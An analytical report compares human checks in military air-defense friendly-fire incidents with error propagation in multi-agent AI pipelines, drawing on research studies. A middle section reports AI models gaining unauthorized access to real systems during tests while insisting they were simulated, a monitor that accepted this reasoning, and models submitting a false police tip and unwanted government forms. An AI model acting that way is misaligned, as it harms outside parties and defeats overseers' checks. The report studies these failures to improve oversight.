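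A human check therefore works only if the person has good information, doubts the label, says so, and reaches somebody who can stop the shot in time. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the check succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Why the captain of the Sides kept quiet

David Carlson, the captain of the frigate Sides, did most of what a good checker should do. He was 18 miles from the Vincennes, with his own radar and a data link that gave him nearly the same picture. When his officers told him the Vincennes had designated the aircraft an F-14, he asked whether it was emitting radar signals or answering the radio, and it was doing neither. He then had his crew point a missile-guidance radar at it. Iranian military aircraft usually turned for home in response, but this aircraft flew on.

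Carlson told his officers that the aircraft was not a threat. It was climbing and slow, its radar was off, and he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. Then he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot it down at 20 miles. Carlson reviewed the evidence again and began to doubt himself. The Vincennes had the Aegis system and an intelligence team aboard, and he thought that Rogers "must know something I don't know". He was still trying to work out why he was wrong when the Vincennes fired.

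Cox writes that Carlson had assessed the aircraft as a civilian airliner. But by Carlson's own account, he still thought it was an F-14, though a harmless one, and learned about the civilian code only after the missiles had launched. His IFF specialists, in the same control room, had recognized the code at almost the moment of launch. He later said that if they had come forward sooner, and if he had pushed for another look, he might have told Rogers that the aircraft seemed to be commercial.

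Carlson deferred to the Vincennes crew's interpretation of their radar, which also showed the aircraft climbing. It was sensible to think that an Aegis cruiser had the better radar, but he did not know that people on board were reporting a dive. He had about three minutes in which he could have radioed only that he saw the aircraft climbing through 7,000 feet. That would have given Rogers a specific claim to check, without Carlson having to prove that the aircraft was an airliner.

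Captain Robert Hattan, Carlson's predecessor as commander of the Sides, had successfully challenged Rogers a month earlier. On June 2, Rogers took control of the frigate and ordered it to fall in about 1,500 yards behind an Iranian warship that was searching a merchant vessel. Hattan thought this would inflame the situation and protested by radio. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off. Carlson was in the control room at the time, preparing to take over the Sides.

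Hattan was objecting to an order he had received himself, and he was confident about the facts. Carlson would have been questioning another captain's reading of equipment more advanced than Carlson's. Carlson was also a commander at the time, one rank below Rogers. These differences could explain why Hattan spoke up and Carlson did not, although Carlson never cited rank as a reason.

Carlson gave this account in 1992, after he had become a public critic of Rogers, and he may have remembered events as more clear-cut than they were. Rogers's memoir presents Rogers as the cautious one in the June confrontation. But Hattan confirmed Carlson's version to Evans, and Carlson's account of July 3 is unflattering to Carlson himself.

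### Almost five minutes without an order

The Truman's strike group used what the Navy calls "command by negation". Eyer explains that subordinate commanders act on their own, while the admiral or his battle watch captain follows events and can overrule any of them. The senior officer's role is much like that of a console operator supervising a weapon in automatic mode. The Gettysburg could fire without the carrier's approval unless someone stopped it.

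After the first launch, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of possible friendly fire spread, but the battle watch captain did not order the ship to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to the investigation quoted by Air Force Times. The second launch came 92 seconds after the first, so only an order within that time could have prevented it. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, Task & Purpose reports.

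An order to cease fire might not have been enough to stop the shooting. TWZ writes that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that there was confusion about what the Gettysburg was shooting at. Others evidently made these calls before the watch captain acted. The carrier and the cruiser also gave the aircrews conflicting information.

The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", which should let a person raise the alarm without explaining it. Investigators also found that sailors had been "trained on, and certified" in forceful backup. The strike group therefore already had a standard warning and training in how to speak up, which people often propose as remedies after such an accident. The investigation blamed weak cohesion and informal communication for the failure to use them. This is plausible, since the cruiser's crew had spent little time with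 the people who needed to interrupt it.

The public accounts do not reveal why the ship spared the third aircraft, who yelled "abort", or what that person had noticed. By then, the crew of the second jet had sent several mayday calls, according to Business Insider. The person who shouted may have heard them, or one of the calls to cease fire may have got through. In either case, the evidence that prevented a third launch would have come from the first two. It probably also helped that "abort" was a clear instruction, whereas Rogers had to interpret the warning "possible COMAIR".

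### Identification by eye: the Black Hawks, 1994

People can make these mistakes even when they see the aircraft itself, though working from symbols on a screen may make them more likely. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had looked at the helicopters before firing, and no automated system had labeled them hostile.

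According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the pilots were searching a no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before other planes entered. They detected two contacts on radar and tried but failed to identify them electronically. They twice reported the contacts to an AWACS, an Air Force radar plane that controlled aircraft in the area. Its crew knew that Black Hawks were flying there but did not tell the pilots.

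Each pilot then made a single pass to identify the helicopters by eye, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see their markings. The pilots said they did not recognize how the Black Hawks' external fuel tanks differed from the weapons on an Iraqi Hind helicopter. The lead pilot decided the helicopters were Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman had not been able to identify them but did not say so. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter.

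The pilots had no urgent need to fire. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat to the fighters, and that the airspace rules were meant to slow such encounters so that commanders could check. The rules required the pilots to report unknown aircraft to a command team aboard the AWACS, which had the authority to stop the fighters. The pilots did not contact the team, but the Air Force's accident board thought it already knew about the intercept.

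People identifying aircraft by eye made many of the same mistakes as crews at consoles. The F-15 pilots did not expect friendly aircraft because their fighters were supposed to enter the zone first. Similarly, the Gettysburg's crew thought every jet had landed. The AWACS crew had the right information but did not pass it on, and the F-15 wingman did not tell anyone he was uncertain.

The electronic check also failed. The head of the accident board blamed the helicopters' use of the wrong code, but GAO found that, with the settings the pilots described, some of their queries should have produced a reply regardless of the code. The Air Force could not determine why the pilots did not get one.

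One accident cannot show whether people or computers identify aircraft better on average, and a slower pass at closer range might have revealed the markings. But people can misidentify aircraft even when they see them directly. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment got nearly a quarter of their practice pictures wrong with no AI to mislead them. After the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to aircrews' daily schedule. This was a good remedy because pilots who know that friendly helicopters are nearby have a reason to make a second pass.

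### Catches, luck and missing records

An aircraft's survival is evidence that a check works only if the check prevented the shootdown. If Riggs's sources are right, Alpha Battery's decision to wait is a clear case of a check doing so.

The near miss of the second Super Hornet is harder to classify. The Maritime Executive relayed an early report that the Navy was investigating whether the missile's guidance had been shut off. The Washington Times later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", but didn't say what had deactivated it. An operator on the Gettysburg may have caught the mistake within seconds of the launch and cut the guidance, or the pilot may have outrun the missile without any help from the ship.

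In 2024, a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone after every check had failed. The drone survived only because the ship's radar malfunctioned, so a navy that judged its procedures by aircraft lost would wrongly count the incident as a success.

Cases where a human check caught an error are also hard to find in the record, because they seldom lead to an inquiry. Alpha Battery's decision is public mainly because Riggs was reporting on the aircraft that its sister batteries shot down. About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, the command team on an AWACS told F-15 pilots to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft because the team suspected a trap. The pilots at first ignored the order, and commanders responded by reminding pilots that they must report to the command team. The accident board never learned of the reminder, and the incident appears in GAO's report only because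 26 people died in the shootdown.

Hawley describes a similar loss of information after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army did not act on reports of Patriot's close calls.

The table at the start of this section therefore shows how checks fail, but not how often. If human checks had stopped 99 mistaken engagements for every one that got through, the inquiries into the shootdowns could look the same. To estimate a success rate, a military would have to record the engagements its crews called off and find out what the targets had been.

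### Why another check may add little

After an accident, it is natural to add another check. How much this helps depends on whether the new check fails at the same times as the old ones. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one shared cause, such as a false report that all three people believe. This cause defeats all three checks for 5% of errors. For the other 95%, each check has its own chance of missing, x. Each check still misses 10% of errors in total, so:

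0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, which gives x ≈ 0.053

The chance that all three miss is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

That is 50 times the independent figure, even though each check is exactly as good as before.

| Number of checks | Errors missed if failures are independent | Errors missed if half of each check's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
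| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

When the checks share a cause of failure, the second removes almost half of the remaining errors and later ones remove very few. A different kind of check would help much more, even if it were less reliable. A fourth check that missed 30% of errors but did not depend on the shared cause would reduce the total from 5% to 1.5%.

Several checks clearly depended on the thing they were checking, although nobody has measured how much they overlapped in any of the shootdowns. According to Rogers's memoir, he asked again about the aircraft's IFF code just before authorizing the launch, and his crew reaffirmed that it was military. The ship's tapes contain only the civilian code for that aircraft, so the second answer probably repeated the first mistake. Admiral Less, in Bahrain, relied on the same report.

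Carlson had his own radar and IFF specialists, so his was probably the most independent check on the Vincennes that morning. But he assumed that Rogers must know better, which made his conclusion depend on the Vincennes too. Giving a checker separate equipment doesn't help if the checker sees the first answer and defers to it.

However, checkers who are kept apart may have less reason to look closely. Carlson would have had less reason to examine the aircraft if he had not known that the Vincennes crew considered it an F-14. A checker could instead record a judgment before hearing anyone else's, which would keep that first judgment independent. This takes time, and it only works if somebody compares the two judgments before firing.

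### What the Army changed after 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns led to calls for more human control. In October 2004, Hawley's team recommended redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers, not the automated system, would make the final firing decisions. It also called for more expert crews. A month later, the Defense Science Board made a similar recommendation and called for training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

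By testing the larger command center, called the Fire Coordination Center, the Army implicitly accepted that two people in a van could no longer handle firing decisions alone. Hawley compares the new center to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because the crews of the Vincennes and later the Gettysburg made their mistakes in such centers. Additional people would help most if they had information the battery lacked, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft.

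The center was part of the 2006 software test in which simulated fratricides recurred, along with lost tracks, tracks matched to the wrong object and broken network connections.

This does not prove the center was a bad idea, because the test crews were undertrained. Hawley had warned beforehand that this would make it difficult to judge the center or the software. An Army evaluation concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army's standard provided. The test had caught these problems, but by Hawley's account, the request sent to the people deciding on the software's release mostly ignored them and described the system as working well.

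The strictest reform was the Air Force's decision to take away Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions remained in place and that the Air Force still had authority over any Patriot shot. In principle, this is a more independent check than a new room at the battalion, because an Air Force controller may know where friendly aircraft are from sources other than Patriot's radars. But the controller needs that information within the few seconds available to respond to a ballistic missile. Otherwise, the controller, like Less, is approving a decision on the word of the unit that wants to fire.

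US air defense systems had also operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody ever defined the term clearly, and officials would say a system met the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. Such a rule guarantees a checkpoint without requiring that the person there be able to detect an error.

By 2017, the Army had improved its training by accepting that Patriot could be wrong and teaching crews how to question the system's labels, using incidents like those of 2003. But it had not lengthened the training much, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script in ways crews had not practiced.

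## How errors travel through chains of AI agents

Aboard the Vincennes, "possible F-14" became "F-14" within a minute because people left out "possible" when they repeated the report. AI agents drop such qualifiers too, and researchers can study this more precisely than any accident inquiry could. They can plant an error at one stage of a chain, run the chain many times, and count how often the error reaches the end. Most of these experiments involve answering questions or writing reports. Many use models that are old or small by late-2026 standards, so the percentages will go out of date sooner than the findings about how errors spread.

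### What one agent passes to the next

Suppose the analyst agent in the network-guarding example classifies a large transfer as theft with only about 60% confidence. It can pass this conclusion on in several forms, and the uncertainty is easily lost in all of them.

| What it passes | Example | How the guess can become a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Probably theft, but I could not check the backup schedule" | The next agent's summary keeps "theft" and drops the rest |
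| A label | "Theft" in the ticket's category field | The field has no room for doubt |
| A tool result | An empty list of scheduled backups | The list looks the same whether there was no backup or the search failed |
| Shared memory | A note that the receiving address belongs to an intruder | Later agents find the note without the reasoning behind it |

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. The next agent needs something definite to work on, so the earlier agent has to commit to an answer while still uncertain. The handoff can then include the answer but omit the uncertainty. Designers could have agents describe their uncertainty in full, but *LProp* (2026) notes that this makes every later input longer and more expensive to process.

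Scores can mislead in a similar way. If a checking agent gives a paragraph nine out of ten for clarity, a later agent may mistake that for an accuracy score. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that later stages can treat one evaluator's narrow judgment as ground truth.

Restrictions also weaken as they pass between agents. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens after an agent rules that work must stop. When the ruling reached the next agent directly, an AI auditor found no loss of information in 120 trials. When the handoff mentioned a deadline before the ruling, or left the unresolved approval for somebody further along, the auditor found a loss in about 28% of trials. A loss could mean that a firm stop had become a caveat, or a named person's duty to approve an optional check.

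An agent could avoid passing on an error by checking the evidence behind the conclusion it receives, but it may not do so. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later agents in a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

### What failed runs have in common

The standard reference on these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri and colleagues. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their taxonomy, MAST, sorts 1,642 records of agent teams at work into 14 types of failure. The records come from seven software frameworks, and the failure types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would be "insufficient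 to address the full taxonomy" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). They compared agent teams to human organizations, which can fail badly even when their members are highly capable.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the original error in each. The first visible symptom typically appeared five recorded steps later. Usually, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and one of the two acted on it. In one group of runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps, and misread observations after a median of 8.5. Misread observations may last longer because they come with a real source that seems to support them.

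In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, there was evidence that contradicted the error, but no agent used it. The directing agent noticed trouble in 41% of these runs, mostly because it keeps a log that shows when the agents are repeating themselves, but it did not respond effectively.

Like the accident inquiries, this analysis covers only failures. It cannot show how often agents use contradicting evidence and recover.

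The spread of errors is also hard to measure. Failed runs often finish without any error message, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), and AI judges that see the same output can disagree about the cause. In an experiment with three travel-planning agents, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that the AI judge could count an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as a new mistake. A study using such a judge would make a team look worse the more openly its agents corrected each other.

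### Following a wrong number through four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026) avoided some of these problems in *The Hallucination Snowball* by using numbers. They built a chain of four agents. A researcher took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's text.

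After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, mostly by 15% to 40%. In Singh and Pawar's example, it changed a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst agent calculated an 8.3% rise from the false figure, and the writer agent attributed the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer agent, which had no filings to check the figure against, praised the reasoning as sound.

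Singh and Pawar then looked for the errors in each agent's text. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, searched for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Text written by | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the comparison program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
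| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. Anyone with the filing can check "$71.2 billion" against it, but to check "8.3%" they must first find out which two numbers the analyst compared. Part of the decline may be harmless, though, because a short report leaves out many figures, and omitted figures can't be detected. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with another model and no checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures remained in the final report.

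They used this second chain to test where checks work best.

| | No check | One check at the end | A check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their comparison was uneven, because each check at a handoff gave the next agent instructions on what to correct, while the check at the end could only flag an error in a finished report. The final check might have done much better if it had sent the report back for revision.

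Late checks may be more useful than the authors suggest, provided the checker has the source. They argue that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative, because the last of the three handoff checks flagged only 10.7% of them. But only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text by then, and in the earlier experiment the comparison program found 65% of the errors in the writer's text.

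The case for checking early is still strong. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged 76.9%, so the later two caught only about 6% of what the first had missed. All three used the same method, so an error that got past one usually got past the others. This is the problem of dependent checks described in the previous section.

The evaluator scored quality only by whether a report was consistent with itself, so a report could score well while using a false number consistently. The checked reports scored lower mainly because they had gaps. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed a wrong figure but the next agent did not supply the right one. Only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm.

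### One misinformed agent or a bad shared source

In Singh and Pawar's chain, no later agent had the filings, so none had information that contradicted a wrong figure. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which most agents could still have the right information. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six arrangements, including a simple chain, a vote and a debate. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

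Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when a single agent received false information, and by 16 to 27 points when the false information was in the input that all the agents shared. In the second case, no agent had a correct version to compare it with, as when every Patriot battery has the same mistyped flight corridor.

The effect of a shared error also depended on how the agents were arranged. More communication does not help if they all start from the same false document. With one of the models, accuracy under such an error fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a design with rounds of feedback.

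The agent with the worst output is often not the one at fault. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent on purpose and tried to work out which it was. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time. They did better, at 77%, by first subtracting the damage each agent had inherited:

local fault = decline in this agent's work − decline explained by earlier agents

In a separate test, restoring the instructions of one agent chosen this way raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of a healthy team.

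Repetition also spreads errors. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modeled how a false claim moves through a group that talks in rounds. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim in order to reject it. If each colleague who holds the claim has a chance β of passing it on in a given round, an agent that hears from k such colleagues adopts it with probability:

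1 − (1 − β)^k

In groups where agents talked directly to one another, the best-fitting β for the experiments was 0.37, which means that one colleague persuades an agent 37% of the time, three persuade it 75% of the time, and five 90%. The claim eventually reached about 98% of the agents in these groups. In layered teams, β was 0.92 and the claim reached 92% of agents. Once agents had adopted a claim, their estimated chance of dropping it was at most 2.5% per round.

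These figures probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because the researchers put the false claim in the first agent's instructions, which agents are meant to follow. The formula also treats each colleague as a separate attempt to persuade an agent. Agents may behave this way, but it is a mistake to count colleagues as independent evidence if they all got the claim from the same source. The Patriot crews may have made that mistake before they shot down Nathan White's F/A-18.

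### Teams that correct errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and task set, with matched computing budgets. It reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

The 17-fold figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The rate of failed tasks rose much less.

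| Design | Tasks completed | Reported error amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Team with a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column follows from the completion rates, and the paper itself gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent agents also never saw each other's work, because the system only joined their answers at the end. The 17.2 is therefore not evidence about errors passing from one agent to another. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification did not predict performance once they accounted for other measures.

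The same experiments are good evidence that teams of agents can correct errors. Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in designs where a coordinator or other agents checked the work. They fell by 31.4% in financial analysis, where the answers were structured numbers and easier to verify. Having a coordinator also made agents less likely to leave out something the team had already established, a common problem in handoffs. This happened in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator and 24.1% with independent agents.

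Fewer factual errors did not always mean more finished work. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for single agents. In a planning task set in Minecraft, the teams succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 57% for single agents. Agents could research parts of the financial questions separately, but each planning step depended on the one before. Teams with a coordinator also took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, which left less of a fixed budget for the task itself.

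### Models that make the same mistake

Using one model to check another helps most when the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, using 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. The two models often chose the same wrong answer. Related models agreed especially often, but so did some with no known connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

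More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. A company that pairs the two best models may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

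The vote also did worse because it gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, so shared mistakes explain only part of the gap. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since a well-written wrong option is meant to be tempting.

Mixing models doesn't reliably help either. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse with mixed models than with copies of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, largely because of their stronger member. These tests measured overall success, so a mixed team might still be better at catching a particular kind of error.

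### When an AI reviewer helps

An AI reviewer is another stage in the chain and can fail for the same reasons as earlier stages. In Singh and Pawar's chain, the reviewer agent saw the finished report but not the filings, and the share of errors that the two detection methods could find barely changed after its review. By contrast, a simple program with the right figures caught most errors at the first handoff.

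A reviewer without the source has to judge whether a claim is plausible, which works better for some errors than others. The best model that Singh and Pawar tested caught 98% of the altered percentages but only 86% of the altered dollar amounts. This is presumably because a percentage that is ten points too high often looks odd, while $71.2 billion is a believable figure for a large company's costs.

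Reviewers can also remove correct answers. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, criticism from other agents led a team to abandon a correct minority view. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that more capable models may make this worse, because they write more persuasive explanations, which lead other agents to defer to them.

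### A model that explained away the evidence

Some of the most detailed evidence on what a reviewer should see comes from agents that worked alone. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a September follow-up, Anthropic added a fourth incident and examined the first three closely.

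Each run involved only one agent. But the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and in that time the models built on their own earlier conclusions, much as a later agent in a chain builds on those of an earlier one.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real systems as simulated. Anthropic later showed each result the model had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, but during the incident the original had clearly recognized signs of the real internet in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

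The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original did not. But the original called its surroundings simulated in 72% of its actions, so it did address the question without being asked. A reviewer that uses the same model as the author can therefore catch some of the author's mistakes if it sees the evidence without the author's interpretation.

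A reviewer that reads an agent's interpretation may accept it. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact. It would have caught two of the three main incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Carlson, aboard the Sides, similarly deferred to the Vincennes.

Anthropic's human investigators made a related mistake. In July, they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs, and instead attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness.

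Two further experiments show that an agent's own earlier work can outweigh an instruction or a fact. A reminder about which systems were part of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it.

The software also condensed the model's long history into a summary twice during the run. After the second summary, the model admitted that it might be affecting real systems in response to about 40% of test questions, up from almost zero. The share did not rise like this after the first summary. Summaries can thus drop a mistaken assumption as well as a justified doubt, and it is hard to predict which will be lost.

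AI reviewers also missed one of the incidents at first. Anthropic had used AI agents to search for test records in which a model might have had internet access, and scanned about 141,000 of them. The search missed some records, including those of the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then screened about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

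### A false tip that looked like success

The second disclosure shows how long an error can last when nothing in the system flags it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was doing an exercise that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled out the site's form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

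Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and the tip had been marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If so, a filter at the receiving end limited the harm long before Anthropic knew anything was wrong.

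Anderson says the same model invented and performed the tasks, so the case is better evidence about slow detection than about handoffs. In a separate incident that Anthropic disclosed at the same time, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before that step. A successful submission looks like a completed task, so a check for error messages would have found nothing. A reviewer would have had to ask whether the model should have submitted the forms at all.

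### Whether newer models change the results

The detection rates are the findings most likely to be out of date. Singh and Pawar showed the altered figures to different models at the first stage, and an older Llama model found 51% of them while a recent Qwen model found 87%. They call the remaining misses a structural limit because intelligence alone cannot reveal that a plausible number is false. That is right in principle, but the best model caught 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which seems high if it was judging only by plausibility. It may have remembered some of the filings, which are public. A newer model would not have that advantage on a company's private data.

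Yu and colleagues' finding about shared inputs seems more likely to hold as models improve. Their largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before they planted an error, yet its teams' accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when the error was in the shared input. A better model might notice more contradictions within a document, but it cannot compare the document with a correct version it does not have.

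Shared mistakes also seem likely to persist, since the 2025 comparison found more agreement among accurate models, and the Colombian law test found strong agreement in October 2026. Newer models will make fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors may be ones that most models would accept as correct. A second model would then add less protection than its accuracy suggests.

Direct testing suggests progress on the tendency to explain away evidence. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the test does not measure how often they would wrongly reach the same conclusion on the real internet.

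## What the air defense record suggests for designing agent pipelines

The shootdowns suggest several ways to stop an early error before an AI agent acts on it. Most are ordinary engineering practices, and databases have used some of them for decades. Researchers tested many of them on AI agents in 2025 and 2026, which provides some evidence of how well they work and what their drawbacks are.

### Two reviewers and 70 flags

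Suppose a company uses three AI agents to clear out unused cloud storage. One lists the storage volumes, another classifies each as used or unused, and the last deletes the unused ones. Of 10,020 volumes, 20 are really unused. The classifying agent flags all 20, but it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 10,000, which is 50. It has classified 99.5% of the volumes correctly, yet 50 of its 70 flags are wrong. (These figures are illustrative, and so are the reviewers' success rates and times below.)

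A person reviews the flags before the last agent deletes anything.

| | Reads only the summary | Checks current use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags caught | 10 of 50 (20%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Volumes wrongly deleted | 40 | 5 |

If the company kept the reviewer who reads summaries, it would need a classifying agent that made only an eighth as many false flags to cut wrong deletions from 40 to five. Checking current use is slower, though. If it takes five minutes per volume and reading a summary takes half a minute, the review grows from 35 minutes to almost six hours. That is nine extra minutes for each volume saved, which is little time to spend if the volume held anything important.

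The closest real test, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap. Eighty volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent had copied the full invoice data into the attachment.

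Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the harmful actions. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5%. A display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect reduced the approval rate to 24.2%, although this further drop could be due to chance. The evidence came from a program that recorded what the agent did, so volunteers did not have to rely on the agent's own description.

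With the linked display, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers approved 86% of the harmless actions instead of 92%. At these rates, the storage company would wrongly delete about 12 volumes instead of 28 and keep about one more of the 20 unused ones.

### Nine measures

The accidents point to nine measures in all. The table shows how each might work in the storage example.

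| Measure | Failure behind it | When agents delete storage |
|---|---|---|
| Pass evidence and uncertainty along with labels | "Possible F-14" became "F-14" | The label comes with the last access date |
| Never reuse an identifier | Track number 4474 passed to another aircraft | A deleted volume's number stays retired |
| Read the current state before an irreversible act | The Vincennes crew reported a descent while its displays showed a climb | The deleting agent checks for new activity |
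| Treat a missing reply as unknown | The Tornado's silence counted as a sign of a missile | An owner who has not answered has not agreed |
| Send fault reports with the data | The Gettysburg's new shift did not know the IFF was failing | A gap in the access log goes on the list |
| Make "hold" and "act" separate commands | Readying the launchers fired them | Restoring the agent's access deletes nothing |
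| Give reviewers a separate source | Three Patriot crews agreed on a missile that was not there | The reviewer looks at network traffic |
| Let any stage halt the chain | The captain of the Sides doubted but did not speak up | Any agent or owner can stop a deletion |
| Rehearse with planted errors | Patriot crews practiced rote drills | Some flags are known to be wrong |

### What should travel with a label

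If the classifying agent passes on only the word "unused", the deleting agent cannot tell a volume that nobody has opened for three years from one whose access records are missing. The label should include the date of the last access, the source of that date, and any other explanation the classifying agent considered, such as a backup that runs once a year. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* reports that a signal of uncertainty made later agents less overconfident with every model tested.

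A confidence score alone is less useful because, as *LProp* points out, it leaves out the alternatives a later agent would need to correct the answer. A score of "60% sure," for example, leaves out the yearly backup. To avoid the extra text of a full written account, the paper's method passes on a compressed form of the model's internal state. This method gave the most accurate answers in all eight comparisons and used the least text. A human reviewer cannot read that format, however, so a pipeline with a human checkpoint would still need a short written record.

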